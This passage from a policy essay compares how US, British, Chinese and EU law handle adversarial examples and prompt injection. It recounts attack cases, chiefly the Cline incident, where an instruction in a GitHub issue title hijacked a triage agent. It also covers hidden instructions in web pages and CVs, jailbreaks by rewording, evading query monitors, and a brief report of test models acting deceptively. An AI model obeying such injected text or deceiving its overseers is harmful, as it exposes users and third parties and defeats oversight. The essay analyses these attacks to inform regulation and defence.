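The inquiry followed incidents in which unreleased models broke into websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. Because the models were the attackers in those incidents, the FTC may have little interest in how easily outsiders can fool them. The FTC hasn't said whether its questions cover prompt injection, which products it is examining or whether it suspects deception or unfairness. It uses demands of this kind to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit, and issuing one doesn't mean it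 has found a violation.

Still, the FTC wants the documents it would need for a case about overstated security. Its lawyers could compare the marketing material with the internal incident reports to check whether a company promised more than its own tests supported. The FTC's earlier demand to OpenAI, in 2023, also focused on advertising. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* lists requests for every public statement about the capabilities and accuracy of OpenAI's products, and for the company's disclosures about their limitations. The demand, which The Washington Post published, also included questions about prompt injection.

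States can bring similar cases under their own consumer protection laws. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

### NIST's voluntary guidance

NIST has published several guides on AI security besides its taxonomy of attacks. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which includes adversarial examples and data poisoning among common security concerns. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An employer that uses a CV-scoring tool, for example, would decide who is responsible for its security, list the ways applicants could manipulate it, test the tool against them and act on the results. Under the framework, organisations should evaluate and document a system's security, but no particular score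 is required.

A July 2024 supplement on generative AI adds prompt injection, and a companion to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework covers the development of generative AI models. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Fatima's *Safeguarding AI* recommends that developers use the software development framework and the guidelines on secure AI development that American and British cybersecurity agencies published jointly.

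In 2023 Musser and colleagues found that federal guidance on AI security was vague and lacked concrete risks or countermeasures. They wanted agencies to set minimum security standards and to provide test facilities or audits as well as written guidance. They took as their example NIST's voluntary programme for testing face recognition products, which lets companies compare their results. In *Addressing the Security Risks of AI*, Dempsey (2023) added that agencies including the FTC had already explained how anti-discrimination law applies to biased AI, and that they should also explain how the law applies to AI security. NIST's later documents are more specific about the risks, but they still let each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable.

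Other laws can give voluntary guidance some legal force. Under a Texas statute on AI that took effect in January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation can defend itself by showing that it substantially followed NIST's generative AI supplement. The statute also protects companies that find a violation through adversarial testing, which gives them less reason to avoid such testing.

### Bills in Congress

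Three bills on the most advanced AI models were before Congress in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and they are aimed mainly at preventing catastrophes, not everyday attacks on AI products.

This is clearest in the FRONTIER Act. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July would require safety frameworks and reports on new models and incidents, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, limits reportable incidents to four kinds: access to or theft of a model's learned settings, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer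 to evade controls. A prompt injection that emptied a few hundred bank accounts would probably not fit any of them. Trahan has since revised the bill, but Hashim and colleagues still call it the least prescriptive of the three.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Whether this would cover attacks on models depends on what the evaluators test. They would have good reason to try jailbreaks, because a model that normally refuses to help with a biological weapon but helps when someone rewords the request is dangerous. They would have less reason to test whether a model follows instructions hidden in a CV.

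The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which might cover prompt injection. If an attacker hijacked an AI agent through an email and the agent deleted another company's files, the developer would not have intended the deletion. But the developer would argue that the attacker did intend it, and that the law is meant for models that go wrong by themselves. Congress could avoid that dispute by stating in the text whether developers are liable for hijacked models.

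Some other drafts mention attacks on models directly but rely mostly on voluntary measures. A predecessor of the FRONTIER Act would have had a federal AI centre develop voluntary guidelines on adversarial robustness, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) lists prompt injection, jailbreaks and tampering among the threats that security measures should address, and provides for voluntary agreements with developers.

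Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a Senate bill that would go further by requiring developers to submit their most advanced models to a federal programme with adversarial testing at least as strong as real jailbreaks. Developers who deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill covers only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, so it would not apply to a small image classifier in a security camera.

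The US government has acted without a new statute. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair helps to lead, told AI companies to report and remedy incidents immediately. It later gave developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Those auditors could test for prompt injection, but the hiring deadline doesn't specify what an audit must include.

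### California and New York

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

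The law's security provisions mainly protect models from theft. The framework must describe how a developer prevents people from stealing or changing the settings of unreleased models. Resistance to altered inputs matters only indirectly. If a developer relies on its model's refusals to prevent a catastrophe, the framework should address jailbreaks that overcome them. An attack that tricked 100,000 email assistants into paying $500 each would cause $50 million in losses, only a twentieth of the $1 billion threshold.

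The governor of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to apply from January 2027. It takes much the same approach, focusing on large developers and severe harm, so neither state's law would help a pedestrian hit by a car that misread a stop sign.

### Britain's voluntary code

The British government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The code covers AI systems in general, including the models in ordinary business software, so it is broader than the American frontier laws. It assigns tasks to developers, the organisations that operate AI systems and those that control the data.

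ETSI took its baseline requirements from the code's 13 principles, which include duties to withstand attacks and to test a system before release. The code recommends that independent testers do this testing. After a major update, a developer must repeat the security tests as if the model were new.

The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the whole document is voluntary, so a company breaks no law merely by ignoring it. The company may still lose customers, because a hospital or ministry can require compliance in its contracts and sue a supplier that doesn't comply. A court deciding whether a company had been careless could also treat the code as evidence of good practice.

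Britain's binding laws deal only with parts of the problem. Since April 2024, manufacturers of connected consumer products have had to avoid common default passwords, tell people how to report security flaws and state how long they will provide updates. The maker of a home security camera must therefore tell researchers how to report an adversarial pattern, but it doesn't have to test for one. Data protection law requires appropriate security for personal data. The Information Commissioner could use this law against a company whose assistant leaked customers' messages after a prompt injection, but not over a robot that failed to detect a person.

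Misleading advertising is riskier in Britain than in the United States. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first. A company that made IntelliVision's claim to British consumers could face a fine for the first offence.

### China's rules and pass marks

China has regulated generative AI services for the public since August 2023, under interim measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with six other agencies. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. The authorities can order a provider to correct violations and can suspend its service if it refuses. The measures contain general duties on security and reliability but don't mention adversarial examples.

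China sets out the technical detail in national standards, labelled GB if mandatory and GB/T if recommended. The main standard on the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025 and is recommended, not mandatory. In practice, providers have little choice but to follow it, because under its 2024 forerunner they were to assess themselves against every requirement before applying to register.

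That forerunner sets specific numerical requirements, which European law lacks. A provider needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer. Testers draw at least 300 of them, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, so a provider can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

These tests use a prepared list of questions, and much of what the model has to refuse is political content that the Chinese government forbids. They don't measure resistance to an attacker, who would reword a question until the model answered. If each new wording had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 64% of the time. A model could therefore pass the official test comfortably and still answer a question it should refuse if a user kept rewording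 it.

Another recommended standard, GB/T 42888, in effect since March 2024, describes how to assess the security of machine learning algorithms, including their resistance to adversarial examples. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024, is guidance that also lists adversarial attacks among the risks of AI models. A Chinese camera maker can therefore find an official method for testing its person detector, but the binding measures on generative AI don't apply to the camera.

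### The three countries compared

| Country | Where attacks on models are named | Binding or not | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NIST guidance, but not the FTC Act | Guidance is voluntary; consumer protection law is binding | FTC and state attorneys general |
| Britain | 2025 code of practice | Code is voluntary; data protection, product security and consumer laws are binding | Nobody for the code; separate regulators for each of the laws |
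| China | Recommended national standards, but not the 2023 measures | Standards are formally voluntary but matter for registration; the measures are binding | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |

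## Why legal recognition took so long

The EU AI Act's duty to protect high-risk systems against adversarial examples will first apply in December 2027, about 14 years after researchers described the weakness. About half of that time passed before any lawmaker proposed such a duty. Lawmakers spent the rest negotiating, adopting and postponing the much larger law that contains it. The lack of known victims and the lack of an agreed way to measure resistance explain more of the delay than the lack of a complete fix. Lawmakers had good reason to wait before regulating tiny changes to pictures, but the attacks on AI agents recorded in 2026 make further delay harder to justify.

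### From discovery to legal duty

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Two research groups publish effective attacks |
| 2018 | Lawyers and engineers publish early analyses of how the law applies |
| 2019 | A Harvard research centre proposes compulsory security programmes for some AI |
| March 2020 | CERT/CC warns about all models trained by gradient descent |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act, which names adversarial examples |
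| June 2024 | The EU adopts the Act |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the duties for high-risk systems |
| December 2027 | Article 15 begins to apply to recruitment tools and other listed uses |

In 2018 Kumar and colleagues wrote that judges had rarely needed to decide how existing law applied to attacks on machine learning. They expected the EU to release a liability and safety framework by mid-2019. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies only to products that reach the market from December 2026.

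The 2019 proposal came from the Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* argued that existing security policies could not deal with these attacks because they exploit limits of the learning method itself. It called for "AI Security Compliance" programmes, modelled on the security rules for companies that handle card payments. Organisations would consider the risk of attack before deploying a system, change their IT to make attacks harder and plan how to respond to them. Regulators would make this compulsory for government bodies, their AI suppliers and high-risk private uses, but optional elsewhere to avoid disrupting innovation.

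The delay before April 2021 needs a different explanation from the delay after it. A law that covers everything from exam marking to chatbots took three years to negotiate. Providers of high-risk systems then got two years to prepare, and the postponement added another 16 months. Most of this later delay had little to do with adversarial examples. Causes specific to them are therefore needed mainly to explain the first seven years, and why the United States and Britain still have no similar duty.

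### Few known victims

Lawmakers and judges did relatively little in those first seven years, as one would expect if they respond mainly to harm. Even in 2023, Musser and colleagues found that most attacks had taken place in research settings, with only some evidence of real hackers exploiting newer models. Courts in particular can't develop the law until someone sues.

Past harm doesn't explain what the EU chose to regulate. The Commission included adversarial examples in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, although hardly anyone had recorded such an attack on a recruitment tool or a medical device. Yet the Act imposes no mandatory requirements on spam filters, which spammers have tried to get past for decades. A legislature can act on a risk before it has caused much harm and ignore a common attack whose consequences seem minor.

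Far more attacks may also have occurred than were recorded. Musser and colleagues point out that most of the information came from academics, security companies and firms testing their own systems. They predicted that the problem would go mostly unnoticed until long after attackers had succeeded. Other companies may have had little incentive to disclose an attack, even if they recognized it.

### What a fix changed for SQL injection

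Lawmakers may also have hesitated because there was no fix they could require. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that hidden instructions are not the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". If this explanation is right, we would expect lawmakers to act faster when a fix exists.

SQL injection is a good test because programmers can reliably prevent it by sending commands and user text to a database separately. David C dates the first description of the attack to the 1990s and the peak in attacks to around 2010. By then many websites relied on databases, but few had protection. It took about a decade of breaches to bring better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites.

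American regulators acted well before the peak. In 2003, about five years after SQL injection was first publicly described, the FTC settled a case against the clothing company Guess, whose website had exposed customers' card numbers to the attack. The FTC alleged that Guess had promised security but failed to protect against this well-known attack. Regulators can bring such a case much more easily when they can name the protection the company left out.

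Still, attacks kept rising for years after the Guess settlement. The fix depended on every programmer knowing about the problem and writing every query safely, and many didn't. Better defaults helped because programmers could then write safe queries without thinking about it.

Machine learning has a similar problem with defaults. Software libraries often shrink images before a model processes them, and Musser and colleagues note that most use functions an attacker can exploit, even though safer ones are available. A developer who discovers this after training a model can't simply switch functions, because the model would need substantial retraining to work with images prepared differently. A rule requiring safer defaults could have prevented this weakness years ago, even without a general fix.

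The lack of a fix therefore explains why nobody could write a rule as simple as "separate the commands from the data", but not why there was no rule at all. The Belfer Center had already proposed duties that didn't depend on a fix, and the AI Act now requires measures to detect and respond to attacks as well as to prevent them.

### No agreed measure

Rules came sooner for weaknesses that laboratories could measure. The international standard for testing face and fingerprint readers against physical fakes dates from 2016 and 2017, long before any comparable standard for digital attacks. In 2018, Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to build shared benchmarks so that courts could work out how much care to expect from a company. They also suggested ranking attacks by how much damage they could do, how reliably they worked, how easy they were to discover and carry out, and how many people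 they would affect.

Researchers built benchmarks, but a better attack can lower the score of an unchanged model. They made less progress on ranking attacks by realism, which would have been more useful to a court. A judge deciding whether a drone maker was careless needs to know which attacks the company should have expected, and she can't learn that from a robust accuracy of 60%.

This explanation fits the years after 2024 better than the earlier ones. Late technical standards were one of the main reasons for postponing Article 15. But the Act sets no minimum score, and the Commission could have proposed a duty without one in 2016.

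### Attention to bias and privacy

By 2023, US agencies had given companies clearer guidance on bias in AI than on attacks. Musser and colleagues add that New York's financial regulator had warned insurers about discriminatory algorithms and California had told its new privacy agency to write rules on automated decisions. A 2019 presidential order required federal agencies to document what authority they might have over AI, but many declined to respond or gave superficial answers.

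The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and 2021 proposal covered both bias and attacks, which suggests that concern about bias and privacy did not keep the EU from addressing security.

Like a model vulnerable to adversarial examples, a biased model has a fault that it learned from data, that can affect a whole class of products, and that has no general cure. Regulators could still act on bias, because discrimination law already gave rejected applicants a claim against the employer. They also had a rough measure. Since 1978, US agencies have treated a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If a tool shortlists 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, the women's rate is only 60% of the men's, and the employer has to explain the difference. People harmed by an adversarial example had no comparable body of law. The attention to bias was therefore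 probably in part a result of adversarial examples lacking known victims and measures, rather than a separate cause of delay.

### Shared faults and voluntary rules

Much of the law on unsafe products assumes that a particular product has a fault its maker can correct. If this assumption delayed legal recognition, case-by-case methods should have failed and a general statute should have succeeded, which is roughly what happened. CERT/CC's warning about gradient descent never received a CVE identifier, although a specific flaw in Microsoft's face login did. The first EU law to name adversarial examples regulates AI in general.

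Adversarial examples are difficult to handle because they are widespread and individual companies can't fully repair them. Buffer overflows also occur in all kinds of software, but the CVE system handles them well because each company can repair its own program.

Companies also tend to prefer voluntary rules, and NIST's AI framework and Britain's code of practice are both voluntary. But people outside industry shared this preference. Academics, lawyers and government officials were among the participants in the 2022 workshop who thought it too early for a comprehensive liability law. The Belfer Center wanted compulsory rules for dangerous uses but preferred optional ones for the rest. Industry pressure may have weakened some rules, but there is little direct evidence that it caused the delay.

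### The case for waiting

Some security researchers think the academic literature exaggerated the danger, including Kevin Eykholt, who helped develop the sticker attack on road signs. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers judge defences very strictly but let attacks rely on implausible assumptions. If that is right, lawmakers who waited avoided regulating a largely imaginary threat.

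Their main example is a published attack on software that looks for suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who makes a series of harmless-looking requests to hide an improper one. To plan these requests, the attacker needs to inspect the detection model and know much of the hospital's access log. Thirty percent of one week's log is about 24,700 requests. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140. The attacker would realistically need help from the IT department, whose staff could bypass the detector altogether.

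Eykholt and colleagues also found that attacks outside the laboratory used much simpler methods. In 2018 two fraudsters in China defeated the face recognition in a tax system and issued fake invoices. They used a deepfake app to turn high-quality photographs into lifelike moving images, then used a modified phone to feed these into the software without going through the camera. The tax system apparently allowed unlimited attempts. In another case, the email security company Proofpoint included its spam model's scores in the emails it had scanned. Researchers used the scores to train a substitute model and find messages that the real one would let through. Limiting the number of attempts or hiding the scores would have made these attacks much harder, even with the same models.

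To test such ordinary precautions, Eykholt and colleagues ran two kinds of attack, 100 times each, on an image classifier that had undergone adversarial training. Without monitoring, every attack succeeded, after an average of 21 or 72 queries depending on the method. They then added a program that raised an alarm when it received a series of nearly identical pictures. Only 7 of the 100 attacks with the first method and 13 with the second succeeded before an alarm.

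This is a serious argument for delay. A law based on the research available in 2016 might have forced companies to harden their models against tiny pixel changes. That would have made the models less accurate without stopping someone with a modified phone. Musser and colleagues raise a similar concern. Research on attacks and defences made up less than 1% of AI research by some counts, and much of it assumed that attackers could change individual pixels.

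But monitoring has limits. In the experiment, attackers who sent 35 harmless pictures between attempts raised their success rate with the first method from 7% to 25%, and with longer gaps almost all of them got through. Sending the extra pictures takes time and may cost money, and an attacker who misjudges the necessary gap sets off the alarm. More seriously, monitoring can't detect someone who develops a sticker pattern on a substitute model at home. Eykholt and colleagues accept that a robust model is necessary once the attacker has a finished adversarial example.

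Their argument justifies waiting to set a minimum robust accuracy, but not waiting to require monitoring, limits on repeated attempts or a plan for responding to attacks, because these are the kinds of protection they say researchers have neglected. The Belfer Center's proposal would have covered some of these protections in 2019.

### Attacks on AI agents in 2026

Prompt injection weakens the claim that attackers need unrealistic access. An attacker only has to write text that an AI agent will read, without controlling pixels or inspecting a model.

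The best-documented case involves Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool. In December 2025 Cline assigned an AI agent to sort reports of software problems on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and the agent could run commands on the computer where it worked. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains how an attacker could put an instruction in a report's title to make the agent run commands and plant files. A more privileged program, which had access to the passwords for publishing new versions of Cline's software, would later use those files.

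The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January. Cline did nothing until he published his findings on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes. When Cline replaced the exposed passwords, it deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the password that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline, which stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports that it was downloaded about 4,000 times.

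The altered version installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, without the users' consent. Cline describes the impact as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data. The same access would have let an attacker distribute much more harmful software.

Both sides of the debate about realism can cite this case. The attack didn't require any special knowledge of the model, but it did depend on ordinary mistakes, such as giving the agent too much power and failing to cancel a password. Cline also left a correct report unanswered for more than five weeks, although fixing the weakness took half an hour. A simple legal duty to deal promptly with such reports could achieve a lot without any progress in making models robust.

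Attempts elsewhere were common but mostly crude. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems. They found about 12,000 on 285 of some 24.8 million hosts, and another 3,300 through two other search services. Website operators had placed about 80% of the instructions found in the main search. Some were trying to protect their content or identify AI visitors. The most common instruction told the model to return random numbers.

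Khodayari and colleagues then tested how often 13 models followed such instructions while summarizing web pages. The highest rate was 8%, for smaller models that received a page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models also received the page's structure.

Google reported similar findings in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but little sophistication. However, malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

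Later reports suggest that criminals are taking more interest. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw its first case of hidden text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text designed to make agents send cryptocurrency. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for such attacks by August. These reports show what the attackers wanted, but not how much money anyone lost.

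The distinction between attacks and demonstrations also matters. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents within about ten days in July. One team showed that a browser extension could fake a user's click and make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's email. The software didn't check whether the click was real, an ordinary programming error that an update can correct.

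The best figures on how common manipulation is come from recruitment. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and detected hidden text meant to influence screening in 2,030 of them, or about 1%. In the collection dating back to 2019, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. At one hireEZ service, however, the estimated number of manipulated CVs kept growing because more people applied.

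More than 90% of these CVs contained hidden keywords, such as skills, but no instructions to the model. Applicants were already using this trick in 2019, before language models were common in recruitment. If only explicit instructions count as prompt injection, the total falls from 2,030 to roughly 140, or about one CV in 1,400. A legislator could use the same data to call the problem widespread or rare, depending on the definition.

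The attacks recorded in 2026 show that attackers with ordinary skills can reach AI agents, and that companies can reduce the danger with measures already available. Further delay in requiring those measures is therefore hard to justify, even though recorded losses are still small. The attacks don't prove, however, that lawmakers should have regulated image classifiers ten years earlier.

### Which weaknesses the law deals with quickly

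Courts and regulators seem to act fastest when they can identify a victim, measure the problem, name a responsible party and point to a remedy. The following comparison covers only five examples, so it suggests this pattern but does not prove it.

| Weakness | Victim | Measure | Responsible party | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection in an online shop | Customers whose data leaks | Whether the attack works | The shop | Separate commands from data |
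| Bias in a recruitment tool | Rejected applicants | Selection rates | Mainly the employer | Change or stop using the tool |
| A fake face at a login | The account holder | Error rate for each kind of fake | The manufacturer | Better sensors and checks |
| Prompt injection at Cline | Users who got unwanted software | Whether the attack works | Mainly Cline | Remove the agent's access |
| Adversarial examples in image classifiers generally | Few on record | Robust accuracy, which better attacks can lower | Spread among data, model and product makers | No complete one |

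Responsibility can be unclear even in a well-documented case. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, lists Anthropic among the alleged developers of the systems behind the Cline attack because the agent used Anthropic's model. It lists Cline as both a deployer and one of the parties harmed. Cline is the easiest to hold responsible because it decided what the agent could do and received the warning. A claim against Anthropic would have to show that the company should have made its model harder to fool, and the measure needed to show this is missing.

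The AI Act departs from this pattern by imposing a duty before there were many victims or an agreed measure. A legislature can do this, but a court has to wait for someone to bring a claim.

Some harm may go unnoticed even when a measure and a remedy exist. Zhang and colleagues built a program that searches for text a person can't see and then uses a language model to judge whether someone hid it on purpose. Checking about 200,000 CVs would cost around $20. In a separate test, two general-purpose prompt injection detectors found only 5 and 7 of 100 manipulated CVs, because they look for suspicious instructions and most applicants had hidden only keywords. A recruitment company can catch much of this manipulation cheaply if it uses the right method. But an honest applicant who loses an interview to someone with hidden keywords will almost never find out, so a regulator that waits for complaints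 is unlikely to receive any.
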